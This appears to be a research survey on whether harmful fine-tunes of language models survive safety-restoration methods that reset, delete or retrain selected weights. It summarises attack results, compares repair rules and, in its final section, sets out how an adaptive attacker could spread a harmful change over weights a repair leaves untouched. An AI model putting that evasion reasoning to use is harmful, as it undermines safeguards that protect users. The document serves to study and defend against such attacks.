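# Can harmful fine-tunes survive safety restoration that resets selected weights?

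## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and who is in a position to restore them

Companies that release language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon or defrauding someone. Other people then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to make it good at a particular job. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Safety restoration means changing the model afterwards so that it refuses harmful requests again but keeps what it learned for the job. Some repairs score the fine-tuned model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, by how much each seems to matter for safety, then reset or delete the few that score highest. These repairs are appealing because they leave almost all of the fine-tuning in place, but someone who knows how the scoring works might arrange for the harmful behavior to depend on the weights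 that are left unchanged.

### Weights, gradients and adapters

A language model's weights are numbers stored in large tables, or matrices. The model applies these matrices to a piece of text one after another to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired text a low probability. For each example, the trainer computes the loss and its gradient, which measures, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The trainer then moves each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

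Supervised fine-tuning does this with pairs of prompts and desired responses. If θ stands for the weights of the original model and Δθ for the weight change, meaning the difference between each weight's new value and its old one, then fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p(\text{response}_i \mid \text{prompt}_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

There is no term in that sum for refusals. If the examples contain none, nothing in the objective holds them in place.

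Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of GPU memory, over 780 GB for a model with 65 billion weights according to *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Many people therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original tables of weights and, for each table, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The thin matrices together make up an adapter, a file small enough to share separately from the model. Although LoRA trains few numbers, merging the adapter into the model generally changes every entry of the table, if only slightly.

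Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse. They train it on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or they collect human judgements of competing answers and train it towards the preferred ones. The result is called an aligned model. A base model has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, so it has no refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

### How little data it takes

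In 2023 it became widely known that refusal training is fragile. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten examples of harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of under 20 cents. For Llama-2-7b-Chat it rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and to 80.3% with fifty examples. The test instructions did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had become more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

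Harmful fine-tuning also removes refusals from newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples raised attack success, the share of harmful prompts that get through, to above 70% on Google's Gemma-2-2B and to 72–79% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a model opens its reply with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. Most of these are small open models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on larger commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which a very small proportion of harmful data mixed into harmless data got past content moderation and produced near-maximum harmfulness scores.

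Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with much less data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised the share from 6.2% to 75.4%. Choosing the examples that conflicted least with safety training made the increase smaller but did not prevent it.

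Accidental damage depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. The 75.4% comes from fine-tuning every weight. With LoRA, Guo and colleagues measured 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. Yang and colleagues, who used a form of LoRA throughout, found that the two Llama 2 models they tested stayed below 1.5% after fine-tuning on any of five clean datasets, while Mistral 7B rose from 11.7% to 21.3% on one of them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness scores also rose on models of up to 32 billion weights after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless instruction set.

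A fine-tuned model is harmful if it answers harmful requests that the original refused, whether the change was accidental or deliberate. The difference matters for repair. When the damage is accidental, it falls wherever training happens to put it, and nobody has tried to make it hard to undo. It also seems to be shallow, since Guo and colleagues brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example run with ten examples of refusals.

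### Two numbers for every attack and every repair

The harmful rate is the percentage of harmful test questions that receive a harmful answer. Task performance is the fine-tuned model's score on the job it was fine-tuned for. The measure depends on the job, such as exact matches for database queries or word overlap for summaries. Yang and colleagues measured the harmful rate on 700 harmful questions in 14 categories, and task performance on a held-out test set from each job.

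A repair has to be judged on both harmful rate and task performance, because either alone is easy to satisfy. Resetting every weight brings a fine-tuned model's harmful rate back to its old level, because it returns the original model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, original models scored 0% on writing database queries and fine-tuned ones about 80%, so a full reset would erase that gain. A repair that reduces the model to gibberish also brings the harmful rate to zero. Repairs therefore work within a restoration budget, the share of weights they may change before they stop or damage the task. The repair in the same paper, which resets selected weights, cut the average harmful rate over 125 fine-tuned models from 33.25% to 1.74% and lost 2.93% of task performance.

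An attacker needs a harmful fine-tune to keep working well, because a model that has become bad at its task, or at answering anything, is of little use and easy to spot. Adding harmful examples usually doesn't cause this problem. When Yang and colleagues mixed 1,500 of them into the database-query data for Gemma 2B, task performance was 80.8%, against 80.9% without them, while the rate of harmful responses rose from 4.5% to 62.0%. A customer who checked only the task score would not have noticed the change. On their smallest dataset, which trains a detector of toxic text, the same mixture lowered task performance from 78.7% to 46.1%.

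The harmful rate is also uncertain, partly because researchers measure it differently. Some count refusals and others count harmful answers, but a reply can be neither, for example if it is evasive or incoherent. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) ran a refusal check and a harm classifier on the same 91,090 replies, and the two disagreed on 9,653 of them, more than a tenth. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes their style. It uses another AI model as the judge and also tests each model on 350 harmless prompts. Those prompts matter for restoration because without them, a repair that makes the model refuse everything would look like a success. Measurements are also hard to repeat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation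 Consistency* (2025) began as a comparison of ways to reduce the damage, but became a test, using 150 trained checkpoints, of whether safety scores hold steady across random seeds and training lengths.

### Who holds the weights

A repair helps only if someone who wants to restore the refusals has the model's weights. Whether anyone does depends on how the fine-tuned model reaches its users.

In a **fine-tuning service**, the provider keeps the weights on its own machines. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains on them, and the customer gets a model to query. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download models fine-tuned for its hosted deployments. An attacker can supply only data, while the provider can restore the model's refusals after training and decides whether to deploy it. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, argues in a policy brief that such services nonetheless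 bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

Microsoft screens the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories and blocks those that fail too many tests. But data that passes screening can still make a model harmful. Yang and colleagues ran 1,500 harmful items through five moderation tools, and the best tool missed 392. Fine-tuning on those 392 produced harmful rates of roughly 26% to 51% in three of their five models. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no harmful content. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate from 0% to 87.3%.

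The provider therefore has a reason to restore every model after training, whatever the data looked like, as Yang and colleagues propose. It has the original weights, but they point out that it lacks a reliable way to test the customer's task, so it has to choose a restoration budget without measuring how much the repair harms performance on that task. OpenAI is closing the best-known service of this kind. It shut self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

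On a public hub such as Hugging Face, publishers upload finished weights and strangers download them. The recipient did not see the training and usually cannot get the data, but has the weights and can repair them before use. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a software supply chain. Across seven models, adapters trained only on professional subjects such as medicine or law gave an attack success rate of 69.8%, compared with 1.4% when safety data was mixed into the training. These were base models that had no refusals to begin with, so the 69.8% does not estimate how many refusals an adapter removes. A repair that resets weights also needs an aligned original to reset them to. The recipient has one if the adapter was made for an aligned chat model, but not if it was made for a base model, as in this study.

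Someone who downloads an openly released model can strip its refusals and run the result at home. Only that person can restore the copy's refusals, and they don't want to. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with deliberately removed safeguards on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so taking down an original leaves the copies in circulation. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) put the number of models labeled as having their safeguards removed at more than 6,500 in July 2026. Developers can act against this only before release. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes fine-tuning its own open model, gpt-oss, for maximum capability in biology and cybersecurity to see how bad the worst case would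 be.

People who download a model labelled "uncensored" from a hub want the refusals gone and have no use for a repair. A clinic that downloads a medical adapter from the same hub would presumably run one if it knew of the problem. Whether a harmful fine-tune can survive restoration therefore matters for services and for hubs with unsuspecting recipients, but not for private copies, where the attacker controls the machine and doesn't have to run a repair.

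### Scores, and attackers who know them

Saliency is a score that estimates how much one weight matters for a given behaviour. A common choice is the size of the weight's gradient, which is small if nudging the weight would barely change how the model handles harmful prompts. A selection rule then uses the scores to choose which weights to reset, prune or edit.

In a toy model with four weights whose saliencies are 8, 3, 1 and 1, a restoration that can reset only one weight resets the one that scored 8. This removes the harmful change if it is in that weight, but the change survives if it is spread over the other three and is still strong enough to produce harmful answers. Experiments are needed to show whether the harmful change in a real model can lie outside the highest-scoring weights in this way.

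An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. In this case, the attacker knows the saliency score, the selection rule and perhaps the budget, but not necessarily the prompts the defender uses to compute the scores. None of the harmful fine-tunes described above came from such an attacker; the most sophisticated ones were designed to get past data filters.

An adaptive attacker has much more freedom as a publisher on a model hub than as a customer of a fine-tuning service. The customer can influence the weights only through the training examples, and the provider's training procedure determines which weights change. The customer can query the resulting model and try again, but never sees the scores. A publisher can set the weights directly and test a known repair on a private copy as often as needed before uploading anything. Arazzi and colleagues exclude such a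 publisher from the attackers they claim their repair can stop.

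## How restoration methods choose which weights to change back

For a harmful change to survive a repair, an attacker has to evade that repair's rule for selecting weights, and published repairs use very different rules. The repair that Yang and colleagues ran on 125 fine-tuned models fits the question most closely, since it uses gradients to select individual weights and then resets them to their values in the original model. Other repairs delete weights, overwrite them with values from a third model, or train new ones.

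### Resetting weights by gradient

Yang and colleagues' method uses hidden states. Each layer of a language model turns every token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last token's hidden state, so that state must contain the information about the whole prompt that this prediction requires, presumably including whether to refuse. Yang and colleagues run a model on 256 harmful prompts, record the last token's hidden state at one layer for each prompt, and average the results. They call this average the model's harmful direction, and they call the same average over harmless prompts its aligned direction.

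To check that these averages are related to refusal, they shifted the hidden states of harmful questions towards those of harmless ones in five aligned models, without changing any weights. The harmful rate rose from 0% to 72.6% on Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 45.3% on Llama 2 13B, the most resistant of the five.

Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity to measure how far fine-tuning moves the harmful direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between an original model's harmful direction and those of its fine-tuned versions averaged 0.82 for Gemma 2B and 0.40 for Llama 2 13B. The repair is designed to bring the similarity back to 1 while resetting as few weights as possible. Finding the smallest such set of weights is computationally intractable, so the repair approximates it in rounds.

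Each round starts with the harmful direction of the original model, $d$, and that of the fine-tuned model, $d_f$. The loss is low when they agree:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos(d, d_f)$$

The repair computes the gradient of this loss for every weight up to the layer that supplies the direction. By default, that layer is two thirds of the way through the network, for example layer 21 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Weights in later layers cannot affect a hidden state that earlier layers have already produced, so the repair never scores or resets them. Yang and colleagues decided against using a layer in the middle of the network because the untouched second half could still undo the restored refusals. In their tests, moving the layer from two thirds to five sixths of the way through lowered the harmful rate only marginally and took much longer.

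Next comes a condition on signs. If $w$ is a weight's original value, $w_f$ its value after fine-tuning and $g$ its gradient, the repair may reset the weight only if

$$g\,(w_f - w) > 0$$

Gradient descent lowers a weight whose gradient is positive and raises one whose gradient is negative. The condition therefore holds only when descent would move the weight back towards its original value. It fails for any weight that fine-tuning left unchanged, because $w_f - w$ is zero. Among the eligible weights, the repair selects the 0.2% with the largest absolute gradients and resets those to their original values.

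Here is the rule applied to a toy model with four weights and room for one reset:

| Weight | Original | Fine-tuned | Gradient | Gradient × change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.51 | 8 | 0.08 | Reset |
| b | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.50 | Eligible, but ranks below a |
| c | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6 | −0.60 | Not eligible: descent would move it further away |
| d | 0.90 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 | Not eligible: unchanged |

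The repair picks a, which fine-tuning barely changed. To a first approximation, resetting a weight lowers the loss by the gradient times the change, which is 1.50 for b and 0.08 for a. The rule uses only the sign of that product, then ranks weights by gradient alone. The ranking therefore measures how sensitive the harmful direction is to each weight, not how much of the damage came from changing it. Repeating the repair partly corrects this, because after each round it recomputes the direction and the gradients and excludes weights that already match the original. Weights like b then move up the list.

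The repair runs for 20 rounds by default, and each round resets 0.2% of the eligible weights, which all lie in the first two thirds of the layers. In total, it can reset at most 4% of the changed weights up to the direction layer. The first 21 layers of Llama 2 7B hold about 4.25 billion weights, so the ceiling is 170 million, or 2.5% of the whole model. The true figure is probably closer to half that, because only about half of the changed weights in those layers would be eligible in any round if the signs of the gradients were unrelated to the way fine-tuning had moved each weight.

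An optional rollback protects performance on the customer's task. The repair first runs for five trial rounds. If task performance has dropped by less than 5%, the repair runs for up to fifteen more rounds, stopping early if the drop passes 5%. Otherwise it starts again and undoes a fifth of the resets after every round, choosing them by the same gradient rule applied to the aligned direction. Only 9 of the 125 models needed the rollback. A fine-tuning service cannot use it, because the service cannot reliably test the customer's task, so Yang and colleagues also repaired those nine models without it. The harmful rates stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the earlier ones, and task performance still dropped by less than 5%. However, this second test seems to have kept the early stop, which a service could not apply either.

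### What the 125 models do and don't establish

The harmful rate after repair averaged 1.74%, but results varied widely. Thirty of the models lost less than 1% of their task performance, while fifteen lost more than 4.5%. The repair worked less well after training on classification tasks, where fewer weights can be reset before accuracy drops. The worst result was for Mistral 7B trained to detect toxic text. Its harmful rate after repair was still 47.3% on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, compared with 35.5% for the original model. Yang and colleagues also tested the repair on three newer models whose training data included 1,500 harmful examples. It brought Llama 3.1 8B below its original harmful rate on all five tasks. It lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's rate from above 50% to between 4.3% and 5.1%, about twice the original 2.4%.

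In a further experiment, they trained each of the five main models on 100 examples, all of them harmful. The average rate of harmful answers rose to 41.8% on questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers, and the repair cut it to 0.92%. On HEx-PHI, the repair cut the rate from 69.34% to 1.26%. The models mostly kept their general ability, though Mistral 7B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 40.2% to 38.1% after the harmful training, and to 34.7% after the repair.

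Some repaired models answered fewer harmful questions than the originals had. Mistral 7B ended at 0.7% on BeaverTails, compared with 11.7% before fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues explain that the repair also pulls the aligned direction closer to the harmful one, so the model treats more prompts as harmful. They count this as a gain in safety but report no test of how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. Such refusals could well become more common if the models confuse harmless prompts with harmful ones.

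The experiments did not test an adaptive attacker. Training a model on only 100 harmful examples is clearly an attempt to remove its refusals, but the training took no account of the repair. The low harmful rates are good evidence that the repair handles this kind of fine-tune, but little evidence about whether it would handle one designed to get past it. Keeping the direction secret would not help the defender much either. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of harmful prompts from 256 to 16, the resulting direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the default one. The repair therefore needs few harmful prompts, but someone with the model and a different set of them would compute nearly the same direction.

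### Deleting the largest contributors

A simpler rule comes from Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*. Their repair, also called Antidote, runs a set $D$ of harmful questions with harmful answers through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight the score

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $w_j$ is the weight and $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies. A large weight on a large input contributes a lot to what its layer produces. The formula is the Wanda score, which engineers use to compress models by deleting the weights that contribute least, and which has itself become a target for attackers. Antidote deletes the weights that contribute most on harmful text, by setting them to zero.

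Antidote doesn't use the original model, so a recipient who has no aligned version to go back to can still use it. But its rule also doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning changed a weight. In the toy model above, if all four inputs were equal, Antidote would delete d first because it has the largest value, 0.90, even though fine-tuning didn't change it.

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B themselves, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Antidote lowered the harmful score, their name for the harmful rate, from 79.4% to 64.6%. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. The paper's text gives 20% as the default share of weights to delete, but its comparison of different shares lists the 64.6% under 10%. Deleting 25% of the weights lowered the harmful score to 57.0% and accuracy to about 80%.

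A harmful score of 64.6% is still very high, but the model's refusals were weak to begin with. Even after fine-tuning so gentle that the model learned almost nothing of its task, the score was 52.8%. Relative to that baseline, Antidote undid a little over half of the damage. It did better on a model with stronger refusals. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Antidote cut the average harmful rate from 11.5% to 1.5% but also lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92.4% to 84.9%.

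Huang and colleagues also tested whether Antidote needs harmful text to find the weights it deletes. When they computed the weights' scores on harmless task data instead, the harmful score averaged 68.5% across four levels of contamination, compared with 67.4% when they used harmful text. In a related test, ranking the weights by size alone, without any text, gave 72.1%, compared with about 69% when they used a thousand or more harmful examples. These runs had a different setup from the main experiment, as Antidote's score at 20% harmful data was 68.8% in these runs and 64.6% in the main experiment, so the figures are comparable only with one another.

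These small differences suggest that Antidote's selection is not very specific to harmful behaviour. Most of the weights that contribute heavily to harmful text probably contribute heavily to any text, so deleting them disrupts harmful answers along with much else. This could help an attacker, because a repair that does not locate the harmful change could easily miss some of it. But the repair may still damage harmful answers by removing weights that the model needs to write any fluent answer. The experiments don't show which effect matters more when an attacker has planned for the repair.

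### Safety vectors, reference models and new adapters

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, reset weights as Yang and colleagues do, but choose them differently. Their method, IRR (identify, remove, recalibrate), first trains a copy of the aligned model on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers to make it unsafe. Subtracting the unsafe copy's weights from the aligned model's gives a safety vector, which contains each weight's change from unsafe to safe. If fine-tuning moved a weight in the opposite direction, that change becomes a candidate for removal.

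IRR then ranks the candidates by how much each weight matters for refusing. It measures this by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal over harmful questions, which gives an estimate of Fisher information. The scores come from the original model, before any fine-tuning, so a defender can compute them once and use them for every customer. IRR resets the top-ranking candidates and slightly adjusts the remaining changes to compensate for lost task performance.

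In the main tests the fine-tuning data was harmless, so the damage was accidental. After training Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics, Wu and colleagues found that 80.1% of its replies to harmful questions were safe. IRR raised this to 99.6%, while the mathematics score went from 43.1% to 42.9%. In one further test, they included 1,000 harmful examples in the training data, and IRR kept more task performance than a rival method at similar levels of safety. For that test they added a variant that removes every change opposing the safety vector, then also removes changes that don't oppose it. This suggests that removing the opposing changes might not be enough when the fine-tune is harmful, even without an attacker who knows the rule.

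Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, overwrite weights with values from a model that is safer than the original. They start from two adapters, one from ordinary training on safe answers ($W_0$) and a safer one from training on preferences between answers ($W_a$), and extrapolate past the second:

$$W_e = (1 + \beta)\,W_a - \beta\,W_0$$

With $\beta$ at 0.9, this moves past $W_a$ by 90% of the distance from $W_0$ to $W_a$. The result serves as a reference model. NLSR finds the part of the reference adapter that best reproduces the full adapter's output on safety data, and marks the largest 20% of the entries in that part as safety-critical. (The paper calls these entries neurons.) It then compares the marked entries of the fine-tuned adapter with those of the reference, layer by layer. Layers are chosen at random to receive the reference's values, with a higher probability for layers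 where the marked entries are less similar.

With 5% harmful examples in the film review data, NLSR lowered Llama 3 8B's harmful rate from 56.6% to 20.4% without reducing accuracy. Much of the effect comes from the values NLSR copies in. When Yi and colleagues left out the extrapolation, the harmful rate after repair was 44.4% instead of 29.9% on a news classification task, and 41.5% instead of 25.1% on mathematics.

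SLDR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, selects whole layers before fine-tuning begins. They make one layer at a time of the original aligned model 10% or 20% stronger, then weaker by the same amount, and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "kill time". A layer's score is the difference between the two counts, divided by the size of the change. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, strengthening layer 13 increased refusals the most, while strengthening layer 12 reduced them the most. After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR trains a new adapter on just these two layers, using 100 harmful prompts with safe responses.

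SLDR compares the hidden state of each incoming prompt with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches on the new adapter only for prompts closer to the harmful ones, and all others go to the fine-tuned model as the customer left it. On news classification, this routing raised accuracy to 84.3%, from 72.7% when every prompt went through the new adapter. The harmful rate averaged 0.08% across several levels of contamination, and it was 0.2% even when all the training data was harmful. But the harmful fine-tune remains in place and answers any prompt for which the adapter stays off. When Zhang and colleagues tested harmful prompts in Zulu, SLDR had a harmful rate of 61.5%, only slightly below the 66.8% of a model with no repair.

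Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, select no individual weights. They adjust the whole adapter at once, in a direction that makes harmful text less likely while disturbing the task as little as possible:

$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the direction in which the loss on harmful text rises fastest. The matrix $H_{\text{retain}}$ describes how sharply the loss on task data curves as the weights move. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of this matrix shrinks the step in directions where the task loss is sensitive to weight changes and enlarges it in directions where it is not. The exact matrix is too large to compute, so the method uses an approximation that takes about seven minutes to build on one GPU.

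The idea rests on a comparison of losses before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the two sets of losses had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 on individual harmful texts, compared with about −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary text. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. But the correlations show only that the same harmful texts remained relatively hard for the model to predict. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 1.4% of test prompts before fine-tuning, 25.5% after fine-tuning, and 3.0% after the repair. All of these tests followed fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly data, so they don't show how the method would handle a harmful fine-tune, let alone an adaptive attacker.

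| Repair | What it scores | Data for the scores | What it does to the chosen weights | What it never examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient size, for changed weights that meet the sign condition | 256 harmful prompts | Resets them to their original values | The last third of the layers |
| Huang and colleagues, Antidote | Weight size times input size | 2,000 harmful questions with harmful answers | Sets them to zero | Whether fine-tuning changed the weight |
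| Wu and colleagues, IRR | Importance for refusals in the original model, for changes that oppose the safety vector | 1,000 harmful questions, with harmful answers for the vector and refusals for the importance score | Resets them and adjusts the rest | Changes that agree with the safety vector |
| Yi and colleagues, NLSR | Entries of the reference model's adapter | Safety prompts with responses | Overwrites them with the reference's values | The base model's weights, and the 80% of adapter entries it does not mark |
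| Bach and colleagues, curvature-aware | No individual weights | Harmful prompts and task examples | Shifts the whole adapter | The base model's weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, SLDR | Effect of each layer on refusals in the original model | Harmless prompts with alarming words | Trains a new adapter on two layers | The changes that fine-tuning made |

The repair by Yang and colleagues cannot reverse a harmful change in the last third of the layers. It could only try to compensate for the change earlier in the network. NLSR and the curvature-aware method assume that fine-tuning happened in an adapter that the defender can still separate from the base model. This assumption holds for a fine-tuning service that trains adapters itself, but it may not hold on a model hub, where a publisher can merge an adapter into the weights before uploading them.

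### How much the choice of weights matters

If a repair worked only when it reset a few particular weights, the defender would have to identify them accurately, and an attacker would gain a lot by avoiding the weights the defender selects. The ablations in these papers are mixed on whether the choice matters. In NLSR it clearly does. When Yi and colleagues picked the weights at random, the harmful rate fell from 56.6% to 46.1%. Choosing them by Wanda score lowered it to 31.4%, and their own rule lowered it to 20.4%. Random selection therefore achieved a bit less than a third of the reduction that their own rule did.

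In IRR, the rule for selecting weights mainly preserves task performance. When Wu and colleagues selected weights at random instead, they could still make the model safer, but task performance fell much more. Using only the importance score, without the comparison to the safety vector, had a similar effect.

In SLDR, the choice of layers makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues trained the new adapter on layers other than the two their rule had picked. On Mistral 7B, this lowered the harmful rate from 49.4% to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the standard version. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it lowered the rate from 3.2% to 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for the standard version. Zhang and colleagues present these results as support for their selection rule, but they fit at least as well with the view that a new adapter can teach refusals almost anywhere in the network.

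The rules also select different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues ranked the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their own score and by three scores from other defences. Their top five layers shared two with one of the other lists and none with the remaining two. Some difference is natural, since the scores measure different things, such as gradients on harmful data or changes in refusals. Yi and colleagues found more overlap at a finer scale, where three ways of picking safety-critical entries overlapped by more than 60%. But they applied all three to the same reference model, which they had built to make those entries stand out.

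A repair that resets selected weights has to undo the harmful change itself or restore enough of the surrounding weights to outweigh it. Methods that train new weights, such as SLDR, can bring back refusals without undoing the harmful change. Keeping that change out of the weights selected for repair is therefore a more promising way to evade resets than to evade methods like SLDR.

### Repairs without a list of weights

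Several repairs change the whole model or one layer at a time. They don't rank individual weights, so an attacker can't evade them by keeping harmful weights low in a ranking. However, most of them reduce task performance or are less reliable.

RESTA adds a safety vector, like the one in IRR, to every weight of the fine-tuned model. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its default settings hardly helped, lowering the harmful rate of one version of Llama 2 7B from 59.6% to 56.4%. Strengthening the vector lowered the rate to 0.3%, but across their models this stronger RESTA seriously harmed performance on three of the five tasks. Yang and colleagues also tried a version of their own method that adjusts all the weights and merely penalises large adjustments. On Llama 2 13B, the harmful rate stopped falling at 13%, even after 60 rounds.

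Safe LoRA uses the difference between aligned and unaligned weights to define a set of safe directions for each layer. If an adapter's update to a layer differs too much from those directions, Safe LoRA projects the update onto them, which removes the part that points elsewhere. The method needs no training or data. Its results vary widely with the model and settings. Wu and colleagues found that it made 99.9% of replies safe but cut the mathematics score from 43.1% to 22.6%. In tests by Yi and colleagues, it only lowered the harmful rate from 56.6% to 52.1%. In tests by Bach and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 25.5% to 11.0% with little loss on general benchmarks.

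Panacea optimises the size and pattern of a perturbation and adds it to the fine-tuned weights. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it preserved more accuracy than Antidote, averaging 89.3% against 84.9%. The harmful rate after repair rose with the share of harmful training data, from 1.2% when the data was clean to 7.8% when a fifth of it was harmful. On Mistral 7B, Panacea reduced the harmful rate only from 49.4% to 37.9%.

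The simplest alternative is to train the fine-tuned model a little more, on a single safety example. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered the average harmful rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 11.5% to 4.1% and reduced accuracy by less than two points. When the fine-tuning data was purely harmful, one example lowered the rate from 36.7% to 8.0%. These harmful rates were measured on BeaverTails questions. On three other sets of harmful prompts, the retrained model had a higher harmful rate than the unrepaired model, for instance 22.5% against 15.8% on DirectHarm4.

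## The case for evasion, the case against it, and the view that restoration is not a security measure

A repair that resets only some of a model's weights leaves the rest of the fine-tune in place. Some argue that an attacker who knows how the repair works can put nearly all of a harmful change into weights it won't reset. Opponents answer that the defender can always reset more weights, so the attacker can only force a larger repair. Some developers of these repairs take neither side, because they intend restoration for accidental harm and make no claims about attackers who know how it works.

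### Why a limited budget could leave the harm in place

The case for evasion starts from arithmetic. Take a toy model of 10,000 weights in which the effects of fine-tuning simply add up. Each weight has a sensitivity $s_i$, which is how much the model's willingness to answer harmful requests rises when that weight increases by one unit. If fine-tuning changes each weight by $\delta_i$, the total harmful effect is

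$$H = \sum_i s_i\,\delta_i$$

Resetting a weight makes its $\delta_i$ zero and removes that term from the sum. The defender can reset 400 weights, or 4%. The repair by Yang and colleagues can also reset at most 4% of the changed weights it examines.

Suppose a repair can reset 400 of a model's 10,000 weights, and that 200 weights carry 90% of the harmful effect while the other 9,800 share the rest equally. If the repair finds those 200 and resets them along with 200 others, it removes 90.2% of the effect. If fine-tuning instead leaves those 200 weights alone and spreads the whole effect equally over the 9,800, resetting any 400 of the 9,800 removes only 4.1% of it. A better saliency score wouldn't help, because all 9,800 weights contribute equally. Removing 90% of the effect would take 8,820 resets, 22 times the budget.

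The rest of the case for evasion is that an attacker can come close to this even arrangement in a real model. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) define a successful attack as one that makes the model harmful while preserving its capabilities. They argue that weights with both properties generally exist, because safety training suppresses harmful answers without removing the abilities behind them. A model has billions of weights, and these two requirements leave most of them free to vary. If many settings meet both requirements, some probably avoid any given short list of weights.

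How evenly the changed weights carry the harmful effect matters more than how many weights change. Ordinary harmful fine-tunes already change nearly every weight in the tables they adapt, and Yang and colleagues' repair still works well against them. This may be because ordinary training tends to put the harm in the weights that score highest. A plain gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its sensitivity, so the weight's contribution to $H$ is proportional to its sensitivity squared. If the 200 weights have a sensitivity of 1 and the 9,800 a sensitivity of 1/20, such a step puts 89% of the effect into the 200. Common optimisers partly even out the step sizes, so real fine-tunes are probably less concentrated than this. Either way, the repair's success against ordinary fine-tunes is weak evidence that it would work against one deliberately arranged to evade it.

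A repair also only has to bring $H$ below the level at which the model starts answering, which may not require removing most of the effect. If that level is 1 and the fine-tune reaches 1.5, removing just over a third is enough. But when the 9,800 weights carry the effect evenly, that takes 3,267 resets, eight times the budget, and an attacker could push $H$ further above that level.

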